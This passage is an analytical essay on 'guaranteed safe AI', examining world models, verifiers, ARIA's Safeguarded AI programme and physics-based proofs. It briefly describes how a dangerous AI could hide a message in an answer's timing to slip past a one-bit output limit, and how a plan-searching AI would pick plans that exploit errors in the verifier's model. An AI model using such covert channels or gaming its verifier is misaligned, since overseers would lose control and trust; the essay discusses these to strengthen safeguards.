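Definition 3.1 in the paper sets three criteria for a guaranteed safe AI system. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. Under criterion 3, the world model should include all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are "relevant to the safety specification", and should conservatively over-approximate them if feasible.

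In the notation of the general argument, the verifier proves that M ⊆ P, while criterion 3 is the coverage premise. The definition therefore includes a condition that no verifier can check. A proof can show that the pumping schedule is safe in the model, but the waterworks is "guaranteed safe" in the paper's sense only if the model also accounts for a burst main.

Whether a world model meets the criterion depends on what "relevant" means. The specification can mention only what the model describes. If an effect is relevant only when it changes something in the specification, then a model that omits poison in the water meets the criterion when the specification covers only levels and pressures. If an effect is relevant whenever people would count it as harm, the model must include poison. This second reading states the right goal but not how to reach it, since someone would have to know every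 kind of harm before they could tell whether a model meets the criterion.

The qualifier "if feasible" also matters, because without over-approximation a model might include all the relevant effects but get their sizes wrong, and the proof would then not hold for the real waterworks.

### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. They suggest nondeterminism instead. The world model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check that the specification holds for every combination.

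This works well when people affect the system only through a quantity that engineers can limit. Suppose an AI manages the electricity supply for 1,000 homes, each limited by a fuse to 20 kilowatts. Whatever the residents do, together they cannot draw more than 20 megawatts. The fuses justify this bound, just as the steel plate justified the bound on the tank's inflow, so nobody needs to predict when people will use electricity.

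But a supply built for 20 megawatts would be much larger than the homes need. If each home draws its full 20 kilowatts with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the average demand is 2 megawatts, and the chance that it reaches 3 at a given moment is less than one in a million. The engineers could save a lot by planning for 3, but only if the homes are independent, and they aren't when thousands of people put the kettle on at half-time in a popular football match.

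Choosing the set is harder when the AI talks to people. If the set lets a person do anything after reading an answer, the verifier has to reject every answer, because something terrible could follow any of them. With a smaller set, someone must defend the claim that no reader will act outside it. That claim is especially doubtful when the AI is persuasive, because it may get people to do things they have never done before.

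One possible remedy is to count only the harm that the AI adds. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. But if the set includes a person who behaves well when the AI stays silent and badly when it speaks, the AI adds harm whenever it speaks, so the verifier must still forbid it to speak. To exclude such a person, the modeller has to limit how much the AI's words can influence people, much as the proof about seL4's timing had to limit what the hardware's choices could depend on, though in that case an engineer can inspect the chip.

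### Accurate without being exact

Many people object that the world is too complicated to model. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, has replied that a safety proof needs an accurate model but not an exact one. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature turns out to be 12 or 49. Such a model can assign probabilities to some quantities and only set limits on others. It also doesn't need complete data about the starting state, because it can allow for every starting state that fits the measurements.

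This is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfect simulation. The tank's proof relied on a single inequality, and robust control covers a whole neglected component with one limit on its gain. But a modeller still has to choose temperature as the quantity that matters and find evidence for 50. If the danger comes from pressure, an accurate statement about temperature can be useless.

Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat, and the engineers got good results by representing it with three extra springs. She acknowledges that nobody has certified a limit on the error of this approximation. The robot shows that a crude model can be useful, but its model does not provably cover what the real bat does.

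Ammann's most ambitious example concerns viruses. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, had argued that the only way to predict precisely whether a new virus is harmful is to simulate it in a complete human body over several years. He noted that a leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann answered that only predicting the course of an illness requires such detail. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, she argued, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can interact with those on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in.

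If this worked, the check would overestimate the danger by a wide margin, because it would treat every virus that might enter a cell as harmful, even one that the immune system would defeat at once. Ammann accepts that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies. But the modeller could ignore the immune system, the patient's age and everything else that affects what happens after infection. Like the tank's bound, the check would cover many causes and consequences that the model doesn't list.

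However, people want protection from harm, and the check tests only for infection. Something that harms people without entering their cells in this way, or that harms crops instead of people, changes no variable in the model, so it passes the check. The model would need another variable for each such route, and someone would have to think of the route first. The check could also fail if the model wrongly predicted that two proteins do not interact. Ammann offers the example as an illustration and says the wider system of defences she builds on it is beyond current capabilities.

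Steve Omohundro, another co-author, has described a more modest safeguard, in which a machine that makes DNA accepts only sequences approved by a safety board. The proof would then concern the machine's software and its resistance to tampering, which are much easier to describe than human biology. The board's members would decide what is harmful, so the model would not have to define it. They can consider kinds of harm that no formula mentions, although they can also overlook some.

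### Three critics

Dickson's general objection is that a mathematical proof is about symbols, not the physical events people want guarantees about. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If these figures applied to a single mission, perfect software would reduce its chance of failure from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

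He also asks how a buyer can know that their machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann, who defends the proposal, lists this among the programme's open challenges and writes that someone who did not carry out the verification needs good reason to believe that the proof is about this exact system.

The second critic, a commenter on Dickson's essay, set the problem entirely inside computers, where physics is not an obstacle. The commenter imagined an old database server somewhere on the internet with an undiscovered fault that a particular sequence of ordinary requests triggers. A safety specification would have to forbid a program from ever sending that sequence. Forbidding malformed requests would not help, because these are well formed, and forbidding all requests would work but make the program useless. Someone could describe the fault in the specification only if they already knew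 about it.

The best answer is probably to prove that the server handles every possible sequence of requests safely, so that engineers don't need to restrict the program that sends them. seL4's proofs work this way, since they cover any sequence of system calls from a malicious program. Omohundro says he aims to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, and the commenter agrees that proving a program secure against attack is far easier than proving it harmless to everything else. But this helps only where someone has replaced or verified the server, and an AI connected to today's internet will encounter many servers that nobody has replaced or verified.

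Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the 2024 paper, but declined to be an author because he doubts its central claims. He does not believe that anyone can produce over-approximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful, or specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. He also thinks advocates shift between domains, discussing closed, well-understood ones when they argue that the method is feasible, but current or near-future AI when they argue that rigorous guarantees are important.

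Some evidence supports this complaint. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their proposal as a family of strategies for solving the AI safety problem "in general". In a later, narrower defence, Ammann considers the method best suited to areas with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and says it is not promising for making chatbots safe. She hopes to achieve generality by building many narrow applications. This is a reasonable research plan, but it does not explain what would protect people from a general AI outside those applications.

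Hatfield-Dodds makes a weaker point about monitors. He approves of checking for anomalies during operation but says it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but this one depends on the world model being right. A monitor makes sense alongside the proof because it checks part of that condition, as ModelPlex does for a car.

Ammann suggests another safeguard, for the case where a dangerous AI might hide a message in its answer to a harmless question. She would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and declining, which she calculates would convey at most one bit. This limit ignores the answer's timing. If the AI can choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments, its timing can carry another ten bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time would close this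 channel, just as seL4's developers made the kernel wait before starting the next domain.

### Whether every method has the same problem

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model and give three replies. First, a model can include uncertainty about itself. Second, an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, the objection is "fully general", because every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

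The second reply overlooks that showing a plan is safe requires predicting more than carrying it out does. The AI needs to predict only the events that affect the plan's success, while people need to predict the plan's effects on everything they care about. The AI might also succeed without an accurate model of the whole plan, by correcting its mistakes as it goes, and people may be unable to read any model it does have.

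The third reply is right that unproved assumptions are no reason to prefer another method that also has them. A company that relies on testing assumes, often without writing it down, that the AI will meet situations after release like those in its tests. A reviewer can challenge a written assumption such as "the inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second" more easily than one hidden in a set of test cases. The seL4 Foundation's list of assumptions was useful in this way, because readers could learn from it in advance that the proof didn't cover timing.

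But a world model makes only some of its assumptions explicit. Anyone can question the number 2 because it appears in the model, but the equations look the same whether the author considered poison and dismissed it or never thought of it. The seL4 developers had to write their list separately because nothing in the model stated the gap about timing. Reading a model therefore helps people question its bounds more than it helps them question which events it can express.

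Testing and proof also miss different failures. A test on real roads exposes a car to everything that affects it there, including things nobody has named. If exhaust fumes leak into the cabin, the test driver may smell them even though no engineer has a variable for them. A proof would miss the leak but would cover rare combinations of speed and distance that never occurred in the test. Both methods depend on assumptions. This is a reason to use both, since each can catch failures the other misses, but it does not show that their assumptions are equally safe.

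The third reply therefore answers the claim that guaranteed safe AI is uniquely flawed, but accepting it means accepting that a proof cannot by itself guarantee safety in the world. The definition of guaranteed safe AI already implies this, since the verifier's guarantee holds only relative to the world model. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much confidence the model deserves in a given application, and the word "guaranteed" makes that harder to discuss.

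### A million steps

The paper offers a simple way to include doubts about the model. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the AI provably satisfies the specification relative to the model, then it satisfies it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, the result is 0.999 for a thousand steps. For a million steps it is

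(1 − 0.000001)¹’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

If each step takes a second, a million steps last less than 12 days. 0.37 is a lower limit, and the true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a violation. For example, whoever modelled the tank might never have thought of rain, yet the level stayed below 92 litres.

The formula also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. Suppose the model is certain to fail exactly once, at a randomly chosen step out of the million. Before the start, each step has a one-in-a-million chance of an error, but the chance of completing all of them without an error is zero.

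Ammann argues that guarantees over short periods could still achieve a lot. At the end of each period, the AI would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. Each guarantee is more likely to hold over a shorter period. But if we divide the million steps into a thousand periods, the chance that the model stays right through all of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, which is again about 0.37. Renewal helps only if someone uses the pauses to find and correct errors in the model.

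### Where the number would come from

The obvious way to estimate ε is to run the system and count how often the model is wrong. If the true rate is ε, the probability of seeing no errors in m steps is (1 − ε)ᵐ, or approximately e^(−εm), which falls to about 5 per cent when εm is 3. So m steps without an error give 95 per cent confidence that ε is at most 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

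Dalrymple and colleagues use a less demanding standard in an example about testing. They write that if a car drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without failing, so the test supports the claim with only about 63 per cent confidence. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take three million miles without a failure.

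The amount of testing needed rises quickly when the guarantee has to cover a long period. To keep (1 − ε)ⁿ above 0.99, ε must be no more than about 0.01/n. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300n steps without a failure, so a year of operation requires 300 years of testing, or a year of testing on 300 copies in sufficiently varied conditions. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that, for this reason, such methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a common target for critical aircraft systems, would take about 340,000 years of running a single machine without a failure.

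Engineers often try to reach low failure rates by combining components. In another example from the 2024 paper, two redundant components each have a failure rate of at most 1/n. If their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Two sensors that each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times would then both miss it only once in a million, but fog might blind both at once. Butler and Finelli examined the independence assumption for separately written versions of a program and concluded that experiments cannot justify it at the very low failure rates that matter.

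Another difficulty with counting errors is that someone has to notice them. A monitor that compares measurements with the model can count exceeded bounds, but it would record a day of poisoned water as free of errors if the model has no variable for the poison. Even a very small measured ε therefore gives no information about harm the monitor doesn't register. People who look for harm without relying on the model's variables can find some of what the monitor misses.

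Past errors are also a poor guide to future ones if the AI changes the conditions. The paper mentions that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A more serious problem arises when an AI searches for the best plan that the verifier will accept. Suppose it considers a million plans, and for each one there is an independent one-in-a-million chance that the model wrongly approves it and greatly overrates its benefits. The chance that this happens to none of them is about 37 per cent, so the chance that it happens to at least one is about 63 per cent. If it does, the AI will choose such a plan because it looks best, so the model is far more likely to be wrong about the chosen plan than about an average one.

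The paper warns of a related problem with specifications, where a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a strong planner optimises against it. An estimate of ε from ordinary operation could therefore be far too low for a capable AI. A physical limit such as the fuse or the steel plate is better evidence, because it holds for every plan, including those chosen to exploit the model.

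### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple designed the programme, which has run since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that if the programme succeeded, governments and companies might agree to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

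The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled plans to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without this investment. ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects that would control physical systems and gave priority to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She says ARIA made the changes because AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

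Neither reason concerns the difficulty of modelling the world, and ARIA said that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, so the move to cybersecurity is not an admission that the critics were right. The new focus happens to suit the method, because people design software and verifiers can usually obtain an exact description of it. Nobody has such a description of the economy or the human body. Even for software, important variables can be missing, as the Wi-Fi and seL4 proofs show.

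According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme's theory teams ultimately want to "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". Ammann's plan calls for a "meta-ontology", a common mathematical foundation in which experts can express and combine many specialised modelling languages. It would handle discrete programs, continuous motion and random events together, with few restrictions on the set of possible states. It would also allow both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, in which no single probability distribution applies.

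Suppose engineers know only that the chance of a storm this week is between 1 and 5 per cent, and that a storm has at most a 10 per cent chance of flooding the waterworks. They can conclude that the chance of a flood caused by a storm is at most 0.5 per cent. Using the range is more honest than assuming a single figure such as 3 per cent, but the engineers can do this only because someone included storms in the model. Knightian uncertainty allows for imprecise probabilities of the events in a model, but it doesn't add events that were left out.

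The same applies to the meta-ontology. Ammann compares its most ambitious version to the relational model, the theory behind most modern databases. A relational database can hold almost any table, but someone must still decide which columns the table has. A shared language would make it easier to add a missing variable and combine it with existing models, but someone must first notice that the variable is missing. Ammann recognises that people remain responsible for noticing such gaps. As AI takes over more of the proving, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore also developing tools that help people find hidden assumptions by generating edge cases and counterexamples for them to judge.

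By October 2026, ARIA had announced funding for eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously led HACMS, the programme that tested seL4 on a helicopter. ARIA is also accepting proposals under a £20 million call for software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. Three to six teams will each receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and separate teams of attackers will test the results. The attackers can look for weaknesses that the provers' models do not describe, so the exercises will test the coverage premise as well as the software.

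## Proofs from the laws of physics, and proofs for all possible worlds

ARIA's current projects concern software, which engineers can usually describe exactly. Levels 4 and 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models are far more ambitious. At Level 4, someone has proved that the world model follows from the fundamental laws of physics. At Level 5, there is no world model, and the proof must hold in every possible world. Burst mains, poison and falling boulders all obey the laws of physics, and a proof for every possible world would seem to exclude no events. If any safety proof can avoid ontological closure, it should be one at these levels.

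### Abstractions of physics

Dalrymple and colleagues require a Level 4 model to be a "sound abstraction" of physics. For the tank, let X be the set of physical states, each of which gives the position and speed of every molecule. Let A be a set of simpler states, such as the level to the nearest litre. The abstraction a links each physical state to the simple states that describe it. The laws of physics, f, move a physical state one step forward, and the rule g of the simple model does the same for a simple state. The abstraction is sound if

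f ; a ⪯ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "and then", and ⪯ means that the left side allows nothing the right side forbids. So if physics runs for a second and someone then reads the level, the simple model must have allowed that level. Suppose it allows 88, 89 or 90 litres a second after 88. It is sound only if no arrangement of molecules at 88 litres can lead to 91. (The full definition also allows both kinds of step to be random.)

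One check of this kind covers any number of steps, because

f ; f ; a ⪯ f ; a ; g ⪯ a ; g ; g.

Abstractions can also be stacked. If b is a sound abstraction from A to an even simpler model with rule h, then

f ; a ; b ⪯ a ; g ; b ⪯ a ; b ; h.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building models in layers because they expect the computation to be immense otherwise. For example, a model of fluids could rest on a model of molecules, which could rest on a model of atoms.

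A proof from the laws of physics is sound relative to a model, with physics as the detailed model. The coverage premise is then that real things obey the laws of physics, and there is much better evidence for that than for any engineer's claim about a pump.

### What known physics covers

Dalrymple and colleagues cite the physicist Sean Carroll on how good that evidence is. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), Carroll argues that physicists already know the laws underlying everyday life. These laws are the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity.

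His argument relies on effective field theory, the framework in which physicists now write such laws. Such a theory specifies the energies and interaction strengths at which it applies, so successful tests in that range justify confidence throughout it. If an unknown particle noticeably affected ordinary matter, physicists should have produced it by colliding ordinary particles. Any particles they have missed must be too heavy or interact too weakly to matter in daily life. The current theory applies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves less than 10. It does not cover extreme gravity, such as that near a black hole.

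*On Controllability of AI*, a 2020 paper, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. If Carroll is right, this risk is small, because a better theory would make almost the same predictions within the tested range, just as relativity and Newton's laws give nearly the same results for slow objects. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the specification to forbid moving the system outside that range. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that cosmic rays sometimes exceed the energy limit. Omohundro replied that most carry only 10⁶ to 10⁹ electronvolts, and that the rare ones with far more would be extremely difficult for an attacker to produce.

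Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, argues that quantum field theory gives some reason to doubt a deeper assumption, that events at large scales depend entirely on events at the smallest. She does not claim to show that the assumption is false.

Carroll's claim is also narrower than Level 4 requires. He offers no proof and doesn't claim that physicists understand higher levels, such as living cells or economies. A Level 4 model of a waterworks would need proofs connecting the Core Theory to pumps, pipes and people.

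### Tegmark and Omohundro's programme

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building such connections for machines. A drone or a DNA synthesiser would contain secure hardware that checks a formal rule before every action, and powerful chips would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance. An AI could write both the program and the proof. People would write the specification with AI help, and would need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. One existing checker is 300 lines of Python. They argue that this makes an AI's intelligence irrelevant, since no AI can do what is provably impossible.

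Tegmark and Omohundro's list of unsolved problems includes finding limits on the error when engineers treat a physical device as a computation, which amounts to finding a sound abstraction. They also want a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack on it. They suggest sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration, pressure, "etc." The proof would have to replace the "etc." with either a complete list of ways to disturb the device or a physical argument that any successful attack must trigger one of the listed sensors. The second option would work like the steel plate in the tank's inlet pipe, but they leave both for future research.

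They also argue that only proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that satisfies those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that a safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find out how.

This is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. When the axioms describe the machine incompletely, the theorem shows only that some situation satisfying them violates the property, and the real machine may never be in that situation. Over-approximation produces false alarms in the same way.

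A more dangerous error occurs when a property follows from the axioms but fails in a machine that doesn't obey them. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until electrical interference changes the contents of their neighbours. In the usual digital model of memory, accessing one cell never changes another. Omohundro suggests using an electrical model to prove which access patterns are harmful, then rewriting programs to avoid them.

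Level 4 is attractive mainly because a complete physical state would include physical details that other proofs left out, such as the processor's cache, missing from the seL4 proof, and the packet counter, missing from the Wi-Fi proof.

### Local approximations

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. In his reply, Omohundro cited Carroll and argued that the fundamental laws are complete enough, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, solids and circuits based on those laws.

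A commenter replied that each approximation applies only to particular systems, and that most are based on measurement. Engineers use one set of simplifications for optical fibres and another for friction, and they build in large margins to suppress effects they can't model. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen an experiment on water could not predict how water freezes under pressure.

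Omohundro accepted that engineers rely on measurement but did not see this as a reason to give up on proof. Their handbooks combine physical theory with experiments, and a better theory reduces the number of experiments needed. He pointed out that people safely cross millions of bridges every day, and that engineers designed them using equations and tables whose limits they know. If someone wrote these design rules in a proof assistant, anyone could check that a bridge follows them without trusting its designer.

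He also argued that a proof doesn't have to simulate everything. For instance, a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k obeys mẍ = −kx, where x is its distance from rest. Its energy is E = ½mẋ² + ½kx², which never changes, because

Ė = ẋ(mẍ + kx) = 0.

Therefore |x| never exceeds √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its rest position. Another commenter doubted that a neural network would allow such a simplification. Omohundro agreed that an intelligent system's detailed behaviour would probably be hard to predict, but said engineers could still impose constraints and prove that the system obeys them.

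The example of the bridges is good evidence that measured models can be reliable, but it doesn't support Level 4. A proof that a design follows the rules shows that the design is safe only if following the rules guarantees safety. The first commenter expected to be able to design a bridge easily that followed them and still collapsed, and Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice is unlikely to withstand a powerful adversary. He also said that nobody can yet formally justify, in general, the step from quantum equations to the probabilities of measurements or the step from individual particles to the statistics of a gas. He would add both steps as axioms, but warned that this is risky against an adversary. A model built this way could be very useful, but it would no longer follow from the fundamental laws alone.

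Engineers also have to choose how detailed their model should be. Omohundro mentioned the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The proof is impossibly complicated if it starts from basic physics, but trivial if it starts from a circuit diagram, because the power sources in a circuit diagram never fail. Any useful model is between these two, and the engineers' choice of model determines which failures the proof can include.

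### What complete physics would leave open

Even if physicists knew all the laws and someone had proved every abstraction sound, a proof about the tank would still need a starting state. The laws determine how one state leads to the next, but not which state the world is in now. Carroll's predictions also start from a given quantum state. A main can burst without breaking any law of physics. The Core Theory can describe a cosmic ray hitting a memory chip, but it doesn't imply that one will hit this chip tonight.

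The starting state can't be limited to the tank, either. Light travels 300,000 kilometres in a second and nothing travels faster, so the laws alone allow anything within that distance, including the whole Earth, to affect the tank during the next second. For a guarantee lasting a day, the distance is 26 billion kilometres, nearly six times the distance to Neptune. Almost everything in that region is irrelevant to the tank, but someone has to limit its effects before leaving it out. A proof that covered every starting state physics allows would include one with a lorry full of explosives beside the tank, so it couldn't guarantee anything useful. Choosing the starting states is therefore ontological closure, even though the language of physics can express the excluded events.

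Physics also doesn't define harm. The complete physical state distinguishes a clean day from a poisoned one, because the water contains different molecules. A model of that state therefore includes every physical harm, which is an improvement on a model that records only the level. But the specification still has to forbid the poisoned day, and one commenter asked which arrangement of atoms anyone would call safe. If engineers write the specification in the simpler vocabulary of A, their choice of A determines which harms it can mention, and this is closure again. If they use the full physical state, the model includes the poisoning, but they still have to define it as harmful in the specification.

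Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people can start with properties that are easy to specify, such as preventing anyone from gaining access to a computer without valid credentials. This guarantee would be valuable, but it would not stop a thief with a stolen password, because the password is a valid credential. They also cite a claim that for 15 years the code preventing unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system with that code could satisfy a specification requiring the correct code and still be easy to misuse.

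The size of the calculation is a separate problem. An exact description of n two-state quantum systems generally requires 2ⁿ numbers. For n = 300, this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Limits on the behaviour can also be too wide to be useful if small differences grow quickly. For example, an uncertainty of a thousandth of a millimetre that doubles every second exceeds a metre after 20 seconds. Adlam adds that even if large-scale behaviour depends entirely on small-scale behaviour, the assumptions needed to derive it may be too complex for scientists to write down.

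A calculation that never finishes is not closure, because it gives no false guarantee. It can lead to closure if analysts drop variables to make it manageable without proving that omitting them is safe.

AI may reduce this difficulty. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. The trading firm Jane Street, which is building a formal verification team, reports that AI models have greatly changed the effort required, although they can't construct arbitrarily hard proofs by themselves. Analysts will still need to choose the starting states and define harm, however easy proofs become.

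### Proofs for every possible world

A Level 5 proof makes no assumptions about a system's surroundings. Some properties can be proved this way. Examining the program alone is enough to prove that the tank's controller orders the drain to open whenever the reading is 90 litres or more. The proof holds whatever the gauge reports, even if a main has burst or someone has poisoned the supply. Similarly, one can prove from a lift's program alone that it never sends its two dangerous signals together.

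These properties relate a program's inputs to its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues say that without a world model one can verify only such properties, but people often want to verify how inputs relate to outcomes. Verifying outcomes requires a world model because any output leads to disaster in some possible world. Opening the drain prevents a flood in one world, but in another the drain empties into a hospital basement, and in a third it is blocked. If a proof has to cover every possible world, no controller can guarantee a good outcome, not even one that does nothing. The same thing happened when the tank's model permitted every trace.

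Ladkin's way of weakening a requirement can turn any ordinary proof into a Level 5 proof. For the tank, the weakened requirement is that either something departs from the model or the level stays below 92. This is true in every possible world, but it does not limit the level once the main has burst.

### A perfect cipher and a printing error

Perhaps the best example of a proof that needs very few assumptions is Claude Shannon's proof, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), that an encryption method called the one-time pad has perfect secrecy. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. If the message m and the key k are strings of n bits, the ciphertext is c = m ⊕ k. Someone who intercepts the ciphertext learns nothing about the message except its length.

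For any message m, exactly one key would have produced c, namely m ⊕ c. All 2ⁿ keys are equally likely, so the probability of c given m is 2⁻ⁿ for every m. The overall probability of c is therefore also 2⁻ⁿ, and Bayes' rule gives

P(m | c) = P(c | m) · P(m) / P(c) = P(m).

If an eavesdropper thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the message is an order to attack, they should still think so after seeing the ciphertext. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because trying every key produces every possible message of that length, with no sign of which is real.

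Omohundro praised this kind of cryptography for not relying on unproven assumptions. The praise is fair for the mathematics, since most other ciphers assume without proof that certain problems are hard to solve. But the proof still assumes that the key is random, secret and used only once.

During the Second World War, Soviet diplomats, trade officials and intelligence officers encrypted many of their messages with one-time pads. In early 1942 the makers of the pads printed about 35,000 pages twice. The duplicates went into pads for different users, so a clerk could use every page only once, as instructed, and still encrypt a message with a key that someone else had used. Two such messages can be combined to cancel out the key, as in the Wi-Fi attack. (The Soviet system used decimal digits instead of bits, and a codebook first turned words into numbers.)

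American codebreakers discovered the duplication in 1943. Over the following decades, in what became known as the Venona project, they read all or part of about 3,000 messages. Most of the traffic remained unreadable, as one would expect from Shannon's theorem for pages used only once.

Every ciphertext was still the correct combination of a message and a key, so the relation between inputs and outputs held. The coverage premise failed, because Shannon's model doesn't include a printer who makes two copies of a key. The danger of reusing a key was well known, so closure here didn't result from ignorance. But the clerks couldn't tell from their own pads that the rule against reuse had been broken.

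### The machine that runs the program

Even a proof about inputs and outputs is about a program, but a physical machine carries out the action, such as opening a drain. The philosopher James Fetzer based *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) on this distinction. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer has physical effects that only experience can reveal. He concluded that completely reliable verification of how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

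Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to the journal, calling Fetzer's article ill-informed. They said it misrepresented their field, whose members know that a proof about a program doesn't cover the hardware. Two other computer scientists, John Dobson and Brian Randell, suggested that the field's public image differed from what its members privately understood. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that Fetzer's argument applies to all applied mathematics. An engineer's calculation for a bridge is also about a mathematical model, and people don't consider it worthless for that reason.

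These replies show that Fetzer's argument is no reason to abandon verification, but they don't refute his distinction. That distinction matters particularly at Level 5, because "every possible world" can only include worlds in which the computer runs its program correctly. In some possible world, a stray particle changes the instruction that opens the drain. Tegmark and Omohundro would respond by proving that the hardware works too, but that proof would have to come from physics, so it would need assumptions about the hardware's starting state and which particles might hit it.

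### Sets of probabilities about observations

One can also try to assume something about the world without describing all of it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is meant for an agent that is much smaller than its surroundings and so can't model them exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent considers a range of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for every sequence of observations. Its guarantees usually require one of these hypotheses to be true.

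An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead a set of probability distributions. For the tank, it might contain every distribution in which the level rises by at most 2 litres between readings while the drain is shut. The agent then needs no opinion about the weather or the neighbours' showers, and the process behind the readings can be far too complicated for it to model. The agent chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

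max over π of min over P in C of E(U),

where C is the set of distributions, U measures how good the result is, and E(U) is its expected value under π and P.

Suppose the chance of a flood tonight is between 1 and 20 per cent. A flood costs 100, while draining the tank early costs 5 and prevents the flood. An agent that plans for the worst case assumes a 20 per cent chance, so it expects waiting to cost 20 and drains the tank. An agent that settled on a single estimate of 3 per cent would expect waiting to cost 3, so it would wait.

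In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved that an agent can learn in a repeated version of this problem. In each round the agent chooses an option, and an opponent chooses the probabilities of the outcomes from a set attached to that option. The agent doesn't know these sets at first. For certain classes of hypotheses, the theorem limits how far the agent's total reward can fall short of what it could have guaranteed had it known the sets. The opponent can represent the weather, other people or any other cause, much as a single block in robust control represents everything the engineer left out of the model.

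However, a set containing every possible distribution is as useless here as a model that permits every trace. Every useful hypothesis therefore excludes some distributions, and the guarantee can fail if the truth lies outside all the hypotheses, as it might when a water main bursts. Learning guarantees also generally assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, but an agent that floods a hospital may not be able to.

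Harm that never affects the agent's observations is another problem. In the basic theory, U depends only on the agent's actions and observations. If two worlds give every sequence of observations the same probability under every policy, then each policy has the same E(U) in both. For an agent with only a level gauge, a world with clean water and one with poisoned water can be such a pair, so the agent has no reason to prevent the poisoning. A chemical sensor would let it tell the two worlds apart, but someone has to decide to install one.

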